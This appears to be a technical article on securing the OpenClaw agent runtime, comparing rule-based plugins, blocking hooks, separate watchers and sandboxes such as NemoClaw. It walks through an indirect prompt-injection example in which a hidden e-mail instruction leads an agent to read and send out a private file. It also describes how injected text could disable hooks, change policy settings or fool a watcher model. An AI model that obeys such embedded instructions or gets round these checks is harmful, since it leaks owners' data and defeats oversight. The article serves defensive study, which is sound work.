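# Security Overlays and Replacement Runtimes: Two Ways to Harden an Existing AI Agent Framework

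## Agent runtimes and the two ways to harden one

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and another program, the agent runtime (also called a "harness"), carries them out. The model only produces text. The runtime assembles the model's input, performs the actions requested in the model's output, and keeps the memory and passwords that the work requires. Each request is a tool call, a structured message that makes the runtime read a file, search the web, send an e-mail or run a command. Because the runtime acts on its owner's computer and through its owner's accounts, a bad tool call can do damage that text in a chat window cannot.

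An organisation that already runs an agent runtime can improve security in two ways. It can keep the software and add a security overlay, a protective layer inside or around it. It can also move to a replacement runtime, different software that does the same job and enforces security in its own loop. This choice became practical in early 2026, when developers released both kinds of product for users of OpenClaw, an open-source runtime then a few months old.

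### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) surveys open-source runtimes similar to OpenClaw and describes a procedure they share. The runtime waits for an event, which may be a chat message, a request from another web service or a scheduled trigger. A component called the gateway receives the event and checks whether its sender may talk to the agent, for instance by consulting a list of approved accounts.

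The runtime then assembles the context, which is everything the model will see. Pirch and colleagues express the system prompt, the main part of the context, as a function *p* = *f*(*I*, *M*, *T*, *S*, *C*). *I* is the agent's identity (its name, its manner, its owner's preferences), *M* the relevant memories, *T* the descriptions of available tools, *S* the descriptions of installed skills, and *C* the conversation so far. The runtime starts a message list with *p* and the new event, then passes the list to the model.

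The runtime appends the model's answer to the list. If the answer contains a tool call, the runtime parses it, runs the tool, appends the result and passes the longer list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its maximum number of steps. The reply then leaves through the gateway. This design matters for security because the owner's request, the runtime's own rules and whatever a tool has just fetched from the outside world all end up in the same list.

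OpenClaw follows this pattern. Its documentation page *Agent loop* gives the order as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence, with one turn at a time in each session. Before a tool runs, OpenClaw checks the call's arguments against a schema, which describes the form they must take. The check catches a missing field or a word where a number belongs, but it doesn't test whether the owner wanted the call, so any well-formed e-mail address will pass. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* documents the same kind of loop in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, for developers who want to build it into their own applications.

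An attacker would want to steal or change the material around the loop, especially the credentials. The runtime needs a key to pay for the model and logins for every service it uses on the owner's behalf. These credentials are part of the persistent state, which survives from one task to the next. A well-designed runtime keeps them away from the tools and out of the model's context.

The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied store their memory in text files, some for lasting lessons and others for the day's notes. When the context grows too long, the runtime condenses it, and an error or a planted sentence can then pass into the lasting files and influence later tasks.

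Skills are installable packages of instructions that extend what the agent can do. Pirch and colleagues point out that most skills contain nothing executable. A skill describes how to reach a goal, its description is added to the prompt, and the model decides at run time which tools to call, so the same skill can lead to different actions on different runs. Some skills also bundle their own tools, so installing one of these puts third-party code on the machine.

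### OpenClaw and its security record

Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw as an experiment on his Mac in Vienna. Its first commit dates from 24 November 2025, and older notices call it Clawdbot or Moltbot. By the time Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 and the project passed to a foundation, it had 200,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*. In May, Pirch and colleagues counted 366,200, which made it the sixth most-starred project on the site. Stars are bookmarks, so they are a better measure of attention than of installations. OpenClaw attracted people because its agents can work across local files, the shell, mail, calendars and web accounts, and can extend themselves by installing skills or changing their own code.

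Counts of OpenClaw's security problems vary with the date and with what is counted. In February 2026 AISLE, a security company that searches code for flaws with an AI system, counted 73 disclosures. OpenClaw's own post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* reported 1,309 GitHub advisories filed between 10 January and 30 April, of which the maintainers had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. In May, Pirch and colleagues gave a lower figure of over 100, with 5 critical and 41 of high severity, because they counted only CVEs, the entries in the standard public register of vulnerabilities. Many OpenClaw flaws have a GitHub advisory but no CVE number, a gap that Josh Bressers of the security firm Anchore criticised in remarks that Socket published. Pirch and colleagues also report that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February. The scanning company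 Censys found 21,639 installations exposed to the public internet on 31 January, according to its blog, as quoted by SecurityWeek. *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) gives a number more than ten times as large for the spring, but it is a secondary account of research by the security firm Cyera and best treated as unconfirmed. In September an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, 2 of them high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's news summary *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which adds that the project has repaired all the actionable ones.

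The maintainers argue that such totals are misleading. Of 109 reports marked critical by the end of April, they had closed 95 as invalid. One example in their post is a complaint that an agent which runs commands allows someone to run commands. They write that OpenClaw assumes one trusted person per agent, and that anyone who shares an agent with strangers also shares its tool access. That is a fair answer to many of the reports, but some of the flaws were real. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes one that let a malicious web page extract an access token, connect to the gateway on the visitor's own machine, switch off the safety controls and run arbitrary commands. Version 2026.1.29 fixed it. Defaults also remain a weak point. Version 2.0 added a sandbox for untrusted code and a local store for secrets, but the sandbox is off by default and the store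 keeps secrets unencrypted on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises a report in The Register.

### Prompt injection, and an example to follow

Prompt injection is harder to patch than a hole in code because it exploits the way the agent loop normally works. The term covers any text in material the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, distinguish direct injection, in which a malicious user types the text, from indirect injection, in which the text is in a web page, document or email that the agent later opens. Both work because the runtime combines trusted instructions and untrusted data in one context, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart.

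The running example is an assistant with access to its owner's mail, the web and a shell (the program that runs typed commands). The owner asks it to summarize the morning's mail. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to send a private file to an outside address. The instruction is placed where a human reader would probably miss it.

The request passes the gateway because it comes from the owner. The model's first tool call fetches the mail, and the runtime appends every message to the list, including the stranger's. If the model treats the hidden sentence as an instruction, it next calls a tool to read the private file, and the runtime appends the file's contents too. One more call sends them out by mail, web request or shell command. The runtime does not malfunction at any step. The calls have the right form, the credentials are valid, and a fully patched OpenClaw would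 behave the same way.

The attack can also outlast the conversation. Xu and Chen organize their review by the route such an attack takes. It enters through the context, becomes an action through a tool, may persist in memory or workspace files, and can spread from there through skills and connected services. If the assistant copies the stranger's sentence into its notes, deleting the e-mail no longer removes it.

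A model might ignore the hidden sentence, and better training makes that more likely, but designers of defences disagree about how much to rely on it. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as completely untrusted. They compare it to the user of an operating system, who may fall for a phishing attack, and argue that the surrounding system has to stay safe even then, because models that resist every manipulation seem out of reach for the foreseeable future. They accept defences aimed at the model as a separate line of protection, but never as the only one. For a private file whose loss would do serious harm, theirs is the safer assumption, and it shifts the focus of defence from the model to the loop.

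### Where a defence can intervene

At several points in the loop, other software can inspect, change or stop what is happening. Some of these points are hooks, where the runtime itself lets outside code run. The table shows one turn of the example, with the hooks that OpenClaw documents for plugins.

| Point in the loop | In the example | What a defence can do there | OpenClaw hook |
|---|---|---|---|
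| An event arrives | The owner asks for a summary | Turn away unknown senders | `message_received` |
| The runtime assembles context | Memory, skills and rules enter the prompt | Add written rules, or offer the model fewer tools | `before_prompt_build` |
| The list goes to the model | The stranger's text reaches the model | Filter the traffic, or choose another model beforehand | `before_model_resolve` (choice of model only) |
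| The model requests a tool | It asks for the file, then for a way to send it | Block the call or ask the owner | `before_tool_call` |
| The tool runs | A process opens the file and contacts an outside host | Limit the files, programs and hosts within reach | Operating system or sandbox |
| The result returns | Mail text and file contents join the list | Remove or label suspicious text | `after_tool_call`, `tool_result_persist` |
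| A message goes out | The summary, or the file, leaves | Cancel the message | `message_sending` |
| The runtime condenses the session | The planted sentence may survive into later turns | Check what is worth keeping | `before_compaction` (can observe, cannot veto) |

One further opportunity comes before any of these, when someone installs a skill or plugin and a scanner can examine it.

These places differ greatly in value. Checking the sender does nothing in the example, because the sender is the owner and the hostile text arrives later, in a tool result. Written rules help only as far as the model follows them, and a filter helps only if it detects the hostile sentence. A check on the tool call has the considerable advantage that it does not depend on why the model made the call. However, the arguments don't always show what the call will do. A mail tool's arguments name the recipient,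 but a shell command can start a program whose effects nobody can determine from the command. Limits on the running process catch those effects but provide less information about purpose, because a file read for a good reason looks the same at the operating system level as one read for a bad reason.

All the channels an agent can use to send data out must also be restricted together. The assistant can send the file in three ways, so blocking mail still leaves two. Pirch and colleagues therefore want a single egress policy, the rules on which outside hosts and services an agent may contact, to cover browsing, messaging, mail, shell commands and skills.

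### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for judging such checks since 1972. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported to the United States Air Force on the dangers of sharing computers among people with different security clearances. Earlier defences had focused on keeping outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson's panel asked what could stop a malicious user who was already authorised to run programs on it. The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. One can picture the list as a matrix, with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and the permitted operations in the cells.

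Anderson set three requirements:

1. The mechanism must always be invoked. Later writers call this complete mediation: every access passes through the check, with no way round it.
2. It must be tamper-proof.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure.

The report applied these requirements to GCOS III, the operating system on a Honeywell computer. The hardware checked that a user's program stayed within its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so GCOS III failed the first requirement. The operating system as a whole could not qualify as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large for anyone to verify. On resistance to tampering, Anderson noted that a number of penetration exercises against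 GCOS III had already succeeded.

In an agent, a rule that inspects the mail tool but ignores the shell fails the first requirement. A policy kept in a file that the agent can edit through its shell fails the second. The third leads to the idea of a trusted computing base, which is all the code that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Anderson had already concluded that programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards.

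OpenClaw's trusted computing base includes a great deal of code. *GHSA-275c-xpvc-jgfw* (2026), an entry in GitLab's advisory database, restates the project's position that logged-in gateway operators and installed plugins are trusted unless they cross a separate boundary such as a sandbox. A protection that relies on OpenClaw's own code therefore also relies on every plugin installed alongside it. Pirch and colleagues found the same arrangement in many runtimes of this type, where the model's output, tool execution, memory and file access all share one level of trust. Moving functions out of the core shrinks the trusted computing base only if those functions also lose privileges; otherwise, they observe, it just moves the complexity elsewhere.

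Meeting the standard would not prevent the theft in the example. The assistant may read the owner's files and send mail, so a matrix that grants both permissions allows both steps of the theft, even if the monitor enforces it perfectly. The harm comes from combining the two steps at a stranger's request. Catching it requires a policy on where information may flow, or a person who confirms unusual transfers. Pirch and colleagues suggest labelling untrusted data with its origin and tracking it through later steps, but no widely adopted method yet separates data from instructions inside the model's context.

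### Overlay or replacement: one test

If the original runtime's code still runs the loop unmodified, the added protection is an overlay; if other code runs it, the product is a replacement. This test sorts products better than the terms "secure", "hardened" and "wrapped", which product descriptions use loosely.

Overlays are either in-process or out-of-process. An in-process overlay runs inside the runtime as a plugin, a hook or written rules in the model's context. An out-of-process overlay encloses the whole agent using operating-system limits, a container, a virtual machine or a network gateway. Nvidia's NemoClaw is an out-of-process overlay that runs an unmodified OpenClaw inside a sandbox. IronClaw is a replacement runtime that reimplements the idea of OpenClaw in Rust.

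Pirch and colleagues instead divide the field by design goal, into vanilla, security, minimalistic and wrapper variants. Their wrappers correspond to out-of-process overlays, and their security and minimalistic variants are mostly replacements for an OpenClaw user. Unlike the question about the loop, their scheme does not distinguish plugins that guard OpenClaw from within. The distinction matters because such plugins run inside the trusted computing base they are meant to protect.

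Some products are hard to classify by this test. OpenClaw now accepts plugins that act as harnesses, so a user can install OpenAI's Codex to run the turns of GPT models and gain its controls over individual actions. Codex is installed as a plugin, like an overlay, but it runs the loop for those turns. By the test, it therefore replaces the loop, although the rest of the OpenClaw installation stays in place. OpenClaw keeps its plugin hooks working only on the surfaces that it documents for this arrangement. A hard fork, a changed copy of the upstream code that someone else maintains, is also hard to classify. Most of the code in its loop may be the original, but the loop has been modified and the original project no longer maintains it.

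Anderson's report concluded that security had little chance of being retrofitted to a system designed without it. A defence must also control the operating system while that system acts for a user, and an addition on top cannot do so. The report recommended exploring two designs. One was a new operating system built around a small security kernel. The other put the kernel underneath, in a control program that gave each user a separate virtual machine running an operating system of the user's choice. This second design is close to what an out-of-process overlay does for an agent. Anderson's objection therefore applies mainly to protection added inside a runtime, and much less to protection that encloses the runtime from below.

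### Coverage, compatibility and maintenance

In practice, the choice between an overlay and a replacement depends on three considerations. The first is coverage, or which attacks the protection stops, which depends on the points in the agent loop it controls and whether an attacker can bypass it. An overlay outside the process can block the private file from being sent over the network, but it may be unable to tell which sentence in which e-mail prompted the transfer. A replacement can in principle label that sentence when it enters the context and act on the label later, though testing is needed to establish whether any existing replacement does so.

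Compatibility is how much of an existing deployment keeps working, including the skills, messaging channels, stored memory and settings that people depend on. Pirch and colleagues attribute the use of wrappers to the need for compatibility, since security is hard to retrofit into an agent and an agent's usefulness depends on how much it supports. Their security variants usually have fewer features. This complicates comparisons of coverage, because a runtime can resist an attack by lacking the function that the attack uses.

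Both approaches require maintenance after installation. An overlay leaves OpenClaw in place, so users must keep applying OpenClaw's patches, and the overlay must stay compatible with a program that changes quickly. With a replacement, users depend on another team's release schedule instead of OpenClaw's, and the new runtime has its own undiscovered flaws, with perhaps far fewer people looking for them.

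## Overlays inside the agent process: rules, plugins and hooks

An in-process overlay can protect an agent in three ways. It can put written security rules into the model's context, add a plugin that audits the installation and corrects unsafe settings, or register a hook that inspects each tool call and blocks some before they run. The rules are advisory, because they work only if the model complies. Settings, which the runtime's code enforces, and blocking hooks are enforced checks that still apply when the model is following an attacker's instruction. Products often mix the three, and their descriptions don't always make clear which one provides the protection.

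### Written rules

SecureClaw is an open-source overlay for OpenClaw that the security company Adversa AI released in February 2026. It consists of a skill and a plugin, with 15 behavioural rules and 55 audit checks, according to Help Net Security's *SecureClaw*. ClawHub's *SecureClaw*, the skill's page in OpenClaw's public registry, gives the full text of the rules. Under rule 1, the model should treat all e-mails, web pages and tool outputs as hostile and never follow instructions in them to send data or run commands. Under rule 8, the model should stop and check with the owner if it has read private data and is about to send it elsewhere in the same task.

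Rule 8 describes the theft in the running example almost exactly. A model that follows the rule may read the private file, but it asks the owner before sending anything. But the rule and the stranger's sentence are in the same context, and no code checks the model's next tool call against the rule. If the model follows the stranger's sentence, it sends the file just as it would have without SecureClaw.

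Alex Polyakov, a co-founder of Adversa AI, makes much the same point about competing products. He told Help Net Security that most of them consist only of a skill, and that an attacker who can manipulate the agent's input can tell the agent to ignore the skill. Polyakov was promoting a product that adds a plugin, but his argument follows from how the agent loop builds its context, and it also applies to SecureClaw's own rules, including its kill switch. The launch announcement, Adversa AI's *SecureClaw*, presents the kill switch as a way to keep OpenClaw from running if something disables the protection. In the skill, it is rule 14, which tells the model to stop all actions if a certain file exists. A model that has stopped following the earlier rules can't be relied on to follow this one.

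Rules also take up space in the context. Adversa AI kept the skill to about 1,150 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Polyakov said this was because models lose track of early instructions in a long context and every extra token adds cost and delay to each interaction.

Written rules are only advisory, but they are reasonable protection against careless mistakes, such as repeating a password in a summary. They are weak protection against a persistent attacker. According to OpenClaw's guidance on prompt injection, more capable models within a family resist it better, and the choice of model is a meaningful mitigation. The guidance also cites success rates above 80% for attackers who adapt to state-of-the-art defences, and it recommends hard enforcement wherever the possible damage would be unacceptable.

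### Plugins that audit and change settings

SecureClaw's plugin works mainly on the installation rather than the conversation. According to Adversa AI's product page, *SECURECLAW SECURITY Plugin for OpenCLAW v2.0*, it binds the gateway to the local machine, enforces authentication, tightens file permissions, finds API keys stored in plain text, watches for unauthorised configuration changes and keeps an audit log. These functions address real weaknesses, including the exposed gateways that Censys counted in January.

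Adversa AI claims that injected prompts cannot override the plugin's controls. This is plausible, since ordinary code doesn't interpret a stranger's e-mail as an instruction, but an injection can still work without overriding them. Suppose SecureClaw has restricted the gateway to local connections and set file permissions that shut out other users. The assistant still runs with its owner's permissions, so an injected prompt could make it read a private file and send it, and none of the plugin's listed functions would block the call. According to the launch announcement, version 2.1 added monitoring for unusual patterns of tool calls, which might raise an alarm. Adversa AI describes prompt injection as unsolved and claims only to make it harder.

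OpenClaw does part of this work itself. OpenClaw's *Security* documents a built-in audit command that can fix some of its findings, and on a regular installation the gateway accepts only local connections by default. An audit plugin is therefore useful mostly for checks that the built-in command lacks.

SecureClaw leaves OpenClaw's code unmodified, but its scripts change the configuration and add directives to SOUL.md, one of the files that shape how the agent behaves. The uninstaller doesn't remove those directives, so an organisation that later drops the overlay has to delete them by hand. An automated scan on ClawHub rated the SecureClaw skill suspicious, largely because of the changes to the configuration and SOUL.md. The scan also matched a phrase typical of prompt injection, probably because SecureClaw's own detection patterns contain it.

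### Hooks that can block a tool call

OpenClaw's *Plugin hooks* separates hooks that can make decisions from those that only observe. The most important for security is `before_tool_call`. A plugin registers a handler function, which OpenClaw runs each time the model requests a tool. *Tool call policy hooks* lists what the handler receives, including the tool's name, its arguments, identifiers for the session and, where known, the person whose message started the run. The handler can block the call, rewrite its arguments, or pause the run and ask for approval. No later handler can reverse a block. A request for approval freezes the arguments, so another plugin can't change one, such as the recipient, after the owner agrees. A request that nobody answers counts as refused.

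In the running example, a handler might require approval for any e-mail to an address outside the owner's contacts. When the model requests such an e-mail, the handler detects the unknown address and the run pauses. Web requests and shell commands need separate rules. For rules about files, OpenClaw lists the files that some calls will touch, with a warning that the list may be incomplete or too broad.

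Approval also relies on the owner's attention. Under SecureClaw's rule 10, the model should slow down when its owner has been approving many actions in quick succession. This is a sensible precaution but, again, only advice. Operators also have to turn approvals on, because OpenClaw runs commands on the host without asking by default. Its documentation describes this default as intentional for a single trusted operator.

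A hook can also record verdicts without enforcing them. The plugin in Cisco's *OpenClaw Plugin*, part of the company's DefenseClaw product, uses `before_tool_call` to send each call's name and arguments to a separate process, which returns a verdict of allow, warn or block. One setting determines whether the plugin blocks calls that receive a block verdict ("action" mode) or only logs the verdict ("observe" mode).

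### PRISM: linking checks across the loop

A rule about unknown recipients considers each call in isolation. Li (2026), in *OpenClaw PRISM*, describes an overlay that carries suspicion from one stage of the loop to the next. Its plugin uses ten hooks in five phases:

- as messages arrive and the runtime builds the prompt
- before a tool runs
- after a tool returns
- before text goes out
- when the agent starts a sub-agent, a session ends or the gateway starts.

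Optional separate processes add a scanner, a proxy that applies policy to tool calls, a dashboard and a file monitor.

Each suspicious finding adds to a risk score. Findings in incoming messages count towards the conversation's score, while findings in prompts and tool results count towards the session's, so that one user's message doesn't raise the risk for an unrelated session on the same channel. Scores expire after a set time. As a session's score rises, PRISM first adds a warning to the prompt, then blocks high-risk tools, and finally refuses to start sub-agents. A high conversation score can also stop outgoing messages.

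When the assistant in the example fetches the mail, PRISM undoes common disguises such as invisible characters and scores the text against weighted patterns, but only if the operator has listed the mail tool for scanning. If the text looks suspicious, the plugin passes it to the scanner, which may use a small language model. A bad verdict raises the session's score, and another hook cleans the text before OpenClaw stores it. The model's later request for a high-risk tool can then fail because of the earlier mail, even if the call itself looks harmless.

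This design has gaps. The scanner receives only text that the patterns have marked as suspicious, so a politely worded request from the stranger may never reach it. The check on outgoing messages looks for known credential formats, so it would miss a private contract, which contains none. Li also concedes that a patient attacker could space out the attack so that earlier scores expire.

Li wrote 110 test cases and compared five configurations on 80 of them: 47 step-by-step scenarios that pass through the hooks, 18 cases of tool abuse and 15 of legitimate tool use. The table shows the results with a real language model in the scanner. The counts are calculated from Li's published rates. The last column gives the time within which 95% of cases finished.

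| Configuration | Attacks blocked (of 44) | False alarms (of 36) | Time for 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 0 | 0.007 ms |
| Text patterns only | 18 (41%) | 8 (22%) | 0.05 ms |
| Plugin | 20 (45%) | 7 (19%) | 0.6 ms |
| Plugin and scanner | 24 (55%) | 5 (14%) | 12.5 s |
| Full PRISM | 42 (95%) | 5 (14%) | 15.8 s |

The jump from 55% to 95% comes from the proxy, which runs outside the agent process. Going by Li's totals, the proxy stopped all 18 cases of tool abuse, while the plugin and scanner stopped none. Many of those cases involve callers without permission or access to someone else's session, which the proxy's policy covers. By the same arithmetic, in the 47 scenarios that exercise the hooks, the plugin stopped 20 of 26 attacks, or 24 with the scanner. These rates are much better than those in the table, but the false alarm rate is worse, at 5 of 21 harmless scenarios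 even with the scanner. Harmless text that quotes an attack, such as security training material, is a recurring cause of false alarms.

The delay affects a minority of cases. Half of all cases finished within 2 milliseconds under full PRISM, while those that needed the language model could take many seconds. OpenClaw's runner abandons a handler that exceeds its time limit and moves on. Li allowed the scanner 21 seconds for this test. If the scanner fails, PRISM adds a fixed amount of risk in place of a verdict, which keeps some caution but also produces false alarms.

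Li calls these results preliminary. The person who built the defence also wrote the attacks, the tests ran in a harness rather than on a live gateway, and nobody adapted the attacks to PRISM. The results are good evidence that the layers do different jobs, but a poor basis for estimating the share of real attacks PRISM would stop.

### ClawKeeper and its separate watcher

*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds an overlay with three levels: skill, plugin and watcher. At the skill level, written rules cover the operating system and the messaging app, with versions for Windows and for Feishu, a workplace messaging service. The plugin audits and hardens the installation, checks important files for changes, logs activity and scans the logs for signs of attack. The watcher is a second OpenClaw instance that only supervises the first.

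The plugin shows how easy it is to confuse advisory and enforced protection. In one demonstration, OpenClaw prints a file of notes that contains a GitHub password. With the plugin installed, it gives the notes but withholds the password. Liu and colleagues call the plugin a hard-coded enforcement layer, but they attribute this improvement to rules that the plugin wrote into AGENTS.md, one of the files OpenClaw loads into its context, so the protection still depended on the model following those rules.

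The watcher takes no part in the owner's task. Plugins inside the working agent send it the conversation and a record of each tool call as they happen. If it judges the agent's behavior unsafe, it signals the agent to pause and ask the owner, or to stop. Liu and colleagues show it interrupting a disguised command that would have modified a file, a chain of tool calls that exceeded a limit, and a series of retries after a permission error. In the running example, the watcher would receive a single sequence in which the stranger's mail arrives, the agent reads the file, and the agent tries to send the file.

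They give four reasons for moving this job out of the agent:

- An agent responsible for both the task and its own safety has to trade one against the other.
- An attacker can tell the agent to uninstall a safety skill, as it would any other skill.
- Installed rules stay fixed while the agent learns and changes.
- Outsiders can't verify whether the agent is applying the rules.

The danger of removal is the most convincing reason for using a separate watcher, especially for skills. The complaint about fixed rules is weaker, because developers can update a plugin like any other software. Visibility does not strictly require a second agent, since outsiders can review PRISM's decisions in its audit log. Separation also has drawbacks. A watcher on the same machine uses about as much computing power as a second OpenClaw. One on a remote server can supervise many agents, but it receives the contents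 of their sessions.

To evaluate ClawKeeper, Liu and colleagues ran 140 attacks, 20 in each of seven categories, and had two people judge every run. ClawKeeper stopped 85% to 90% in each category, 15 to 45 percentage points more than the best competing tool. SecureClaw stopped 55% of credential leaks and 65% of attempts to tamper with configuration, and scored 50% on detecting vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues list SecureClaw as not supporting prompt-injection defence, although SecureClaw's rule 1 covers it, so their comparison may understate what SecureClaw does.

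The lead is large, but the test has limits. Liu and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the defence, and with 20 cases per category, one case changes a score by five points. Every case was an attack, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with Li's. The main comparison tests ClawKeeper as a whole, so the watcher's own contribution is unknown. In a separate experiment, the watcher updated its skills and memory over 100 new attacks, and its success rate in defending against them rose from about 90% to 95%. That is a modest gain on a small sample, and because the watcher learns from hostile material, an attacker could influence what it learns.

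### Tampering from inside the process

Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof. An OpenClaw plugin can't meet that requirement. Vulners' *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* records that plugins run in the same process with the same operating-system privileges, so a malicious plugin could in principle disable another's hooks or change what they return. Hermes, an agent runtime from Nous Research, has the same weakness. Its hooks run inside the gateway process with that process's credentials and without a sandbox, according to Nous Research's *Event Hooks*.

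However, a malicious e-mail poses a different threat from a malicious plugin, because the stranger in the example controls only text. To disable a hook, that text must lead the model to make a tool call that changes the files or settings of the hook's plugin, and the hook can inspect that call before it runs. A hook that blocks edits to its own files is therefore partly protected, as long as it catches every harmful call.

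Some calls still get past these checks. PRISM protects selected paths by comparing their text, and it doesn't follow symbolic links, which let one file name stand for another. A shell command that never names the plugin can still start a program that edits it. Changing the configuration is another way around safeguards. An OpenClaw advisory in OSV, a public vulnerability database, describes a safeguard that relied on a hand-maintained list of protected settings. The list did not keep up with new settings, and in affected versions a manipulated model with access to the gateway tool could make lasting changes, including to the operator's policy controls.

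Li accepts much of this objection. PRISM's threat model assumes that the gateway process and the machine keep their basic integrity, and Li describes the audit log as tamper-evident, not tamper-proof. Each entry contains a cryptographic link to the one before it, so a later check can reveal changes to the record but not prevent them. Li also recommends adding protection below PRISM, such as a container or virtual machine.

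Moving the decision outside the working agent solves only part of the problem. An attacker may be unable to uninstall ClawKeeper's watcher, but the watcher relies on plugins inside the working agent to report activity and carry out a pause. If those plugins stop, the watcher keeps running but has nothing to judge. Raising an alarm when reports stop would narrow this gap. Cisco's arrangement likewise needs a working hook inside OpenClaw to enforce its verdicts. ClawKeeper's watcher is also a language model that reads the same hostile text as the working agent, so an injection could target it too.

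The size of the overlay's own code is a smaller problem. PRISM's plugin has about 980 lines, with another 470 in a shared library, and a reviewer could read them all. But the protection also depends on OpenClaw, a far larger program, calling each hook when it should, and some hooks did not fire with Knostic's openclaw-shield plugin. The objection therefore refutes any claim that an in-process overlay is a complete security boundary. The overlay can still help against the stranger's e-mail, because the e-mail has to get past the hook before it can attack the overlay.

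### What a hook can see

The argument for putting security controls inside the agent process is that more information is available there. A network filter may detect only an encrypted connection to the owner's usual mail provider, which looks the same whether the message is a reply to a colleague or a stolen file. A hook can inspect the recipient and the attachment before the runtime sends them, and compare them with the owner's request and the stranger's message. NVIDIA acknowledges in its documentation that NemoClaw supplies isolation and network rules and leaves all application-layer security, including the detection of prompt injection, to OpenClaw.

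Among overlays, a plugin has the best access to this information. A proxy between the runtime and the model can also read the conversation and the calls the model requests, but it lacks details that OpenClaw determines internally, such as whether the requester is the owner. The `before_tool_call` hook gives a plugin the call and its arguments but not the full conversation, so the plugin must collect earlier messages through other hooks and match them to the right session. A plugin needs the operator's permission to use some of the hooks that expose the raw conversation, including one that can stop a run before the model reads the prompt.

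## Overlays outside the agent process: sandboxes and gateways

An out-of-process overlay sees much less of the conversation than a plugin does, but the agent can't remove its limits with a tool call. The main example for OpenClaw users is NVIDIA's NemoClaw. In its March 2026 launch post, NVIDIA argued that an agent with a shell, live credentials and the ability to rewrite its own tools should not be trusted to enforce its own limits, and that the limits should be placed on the environment it runs in.

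Wrapping software that one can't change is a much older idea than AI agents. *Hardening COTS Software with Generic Software Wrappers* (1999), by Timothy Fraser, Lee Badger and Mark Feldman, describes wrappers that run in the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices. They intercept a commercial program's system calls, which are its requests to the kernel, for instance to open a file. A wrapper can refuse or alter these requests without the program's source code. Tal Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) draws on experience with a similar tool to list ways interception fails. A checker may misjudge which file a name refers to, overlook another route to the same file, or approve a request that the program changes before the kernel acts on it. NemoClaw relies on newer Linux features that avoid many of these errors because the kernel itself makes the decision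 at the moment of access.

### NemoClaw and OpenShell

OpenShell is the sandbox software, and NemoClaw is a package that sets it up for a particular agent. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Architecture Overview*, NemoClaw replaces neither OpenShell nor the agent runtime. It supplies a tested configuration, a network policy, a connection to a model and commands for running the resulting setup. It also adds a plugin or adapter to the agent's environment, and instructions for the model on how to report a blocked action. The sandbox's limits don't depend on these additions.

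OpenShell divides its work between two programs, according to the current edition of NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*. The OpenShell gateway stores policies and credentials and manages the sandboxes from outside. (It is unrelated to OpenClaw's own gateway, which receives chat messages.) A supervisor inside each sandbox starts the agent as a restricted child process and enforces the policy. The supervisor is therefore outside the agent's process but inside the same container or virtual machine as the agent.

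The design has changed quickly. An earlier edition of *How OpenShell Works* described a small cluster run by Kubernetes (software that manages groups of containers) inside one Docker container. Today each sandbox can be a Docker or Podman container, a Kubernetes pod or a small virtual machine. The defaults have also become stricter. In April the default list of reachable services included GitHub and Telegram, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), but the current list includes neither. The project's read-me file, NVIDIA's *NemoClaw*, still describes the project as alpha software and directs new users to a different setup method called Agent Configs.

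### Starting the sandbox

At start-up, NemoClaw checks whether the host, the machine that will run the sandbox, is suitable. It selects a blueprint, a versioned package that contains the sandbox image, the network policy and the agent's settings. Before changing anything, it compares the blueprint's cryptographic fingerprint with the expected value. The operator chooses a model provider and a policy tier, which determines how many outside services the agent can contact. OpenShell then creates the sandbox, and the supervisor starts before OpenClaw does.

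The supervisor follows a policy file. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, the sections on files and processes are fixed when OpenShell creates the sandbox, and changing them means destroying it and creating another. Operators can change the network section while the agent runs. A hasty approval can therefore give a running agent access to another host, but not to another folder.

NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* gives the order in which the supervisor applies the limits:

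1. It sets up the separate network, which requires administrative privileges.
2. It blocks some dangerous system calls for itself.
3. The child process that will become the agent enters the separate network.
4. The child gives up its privileges and becomes an ordinary user called `sandbox`.
5. It turns off core dumps, which could write the contents of its memory to disk.
6. It applies the file limits.
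7. It applies the full set of system-call limits.

The order matters because the later limits, if applied first, would block the earlier steps. For example, changing to the `sandbox` user requires reading account files, which the file limits may prevent.

The separate network is a network namespace, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own network connections. In OpenShell, the only connection leads to a proxy, a program that receives each outgoing connection and decides whether to pass it on. Programs normally find a proxy through their settings, which a malicious program could ignore, but here it would have no other way out. For network traffic, this comes close to the complete mediation that Anderson required.

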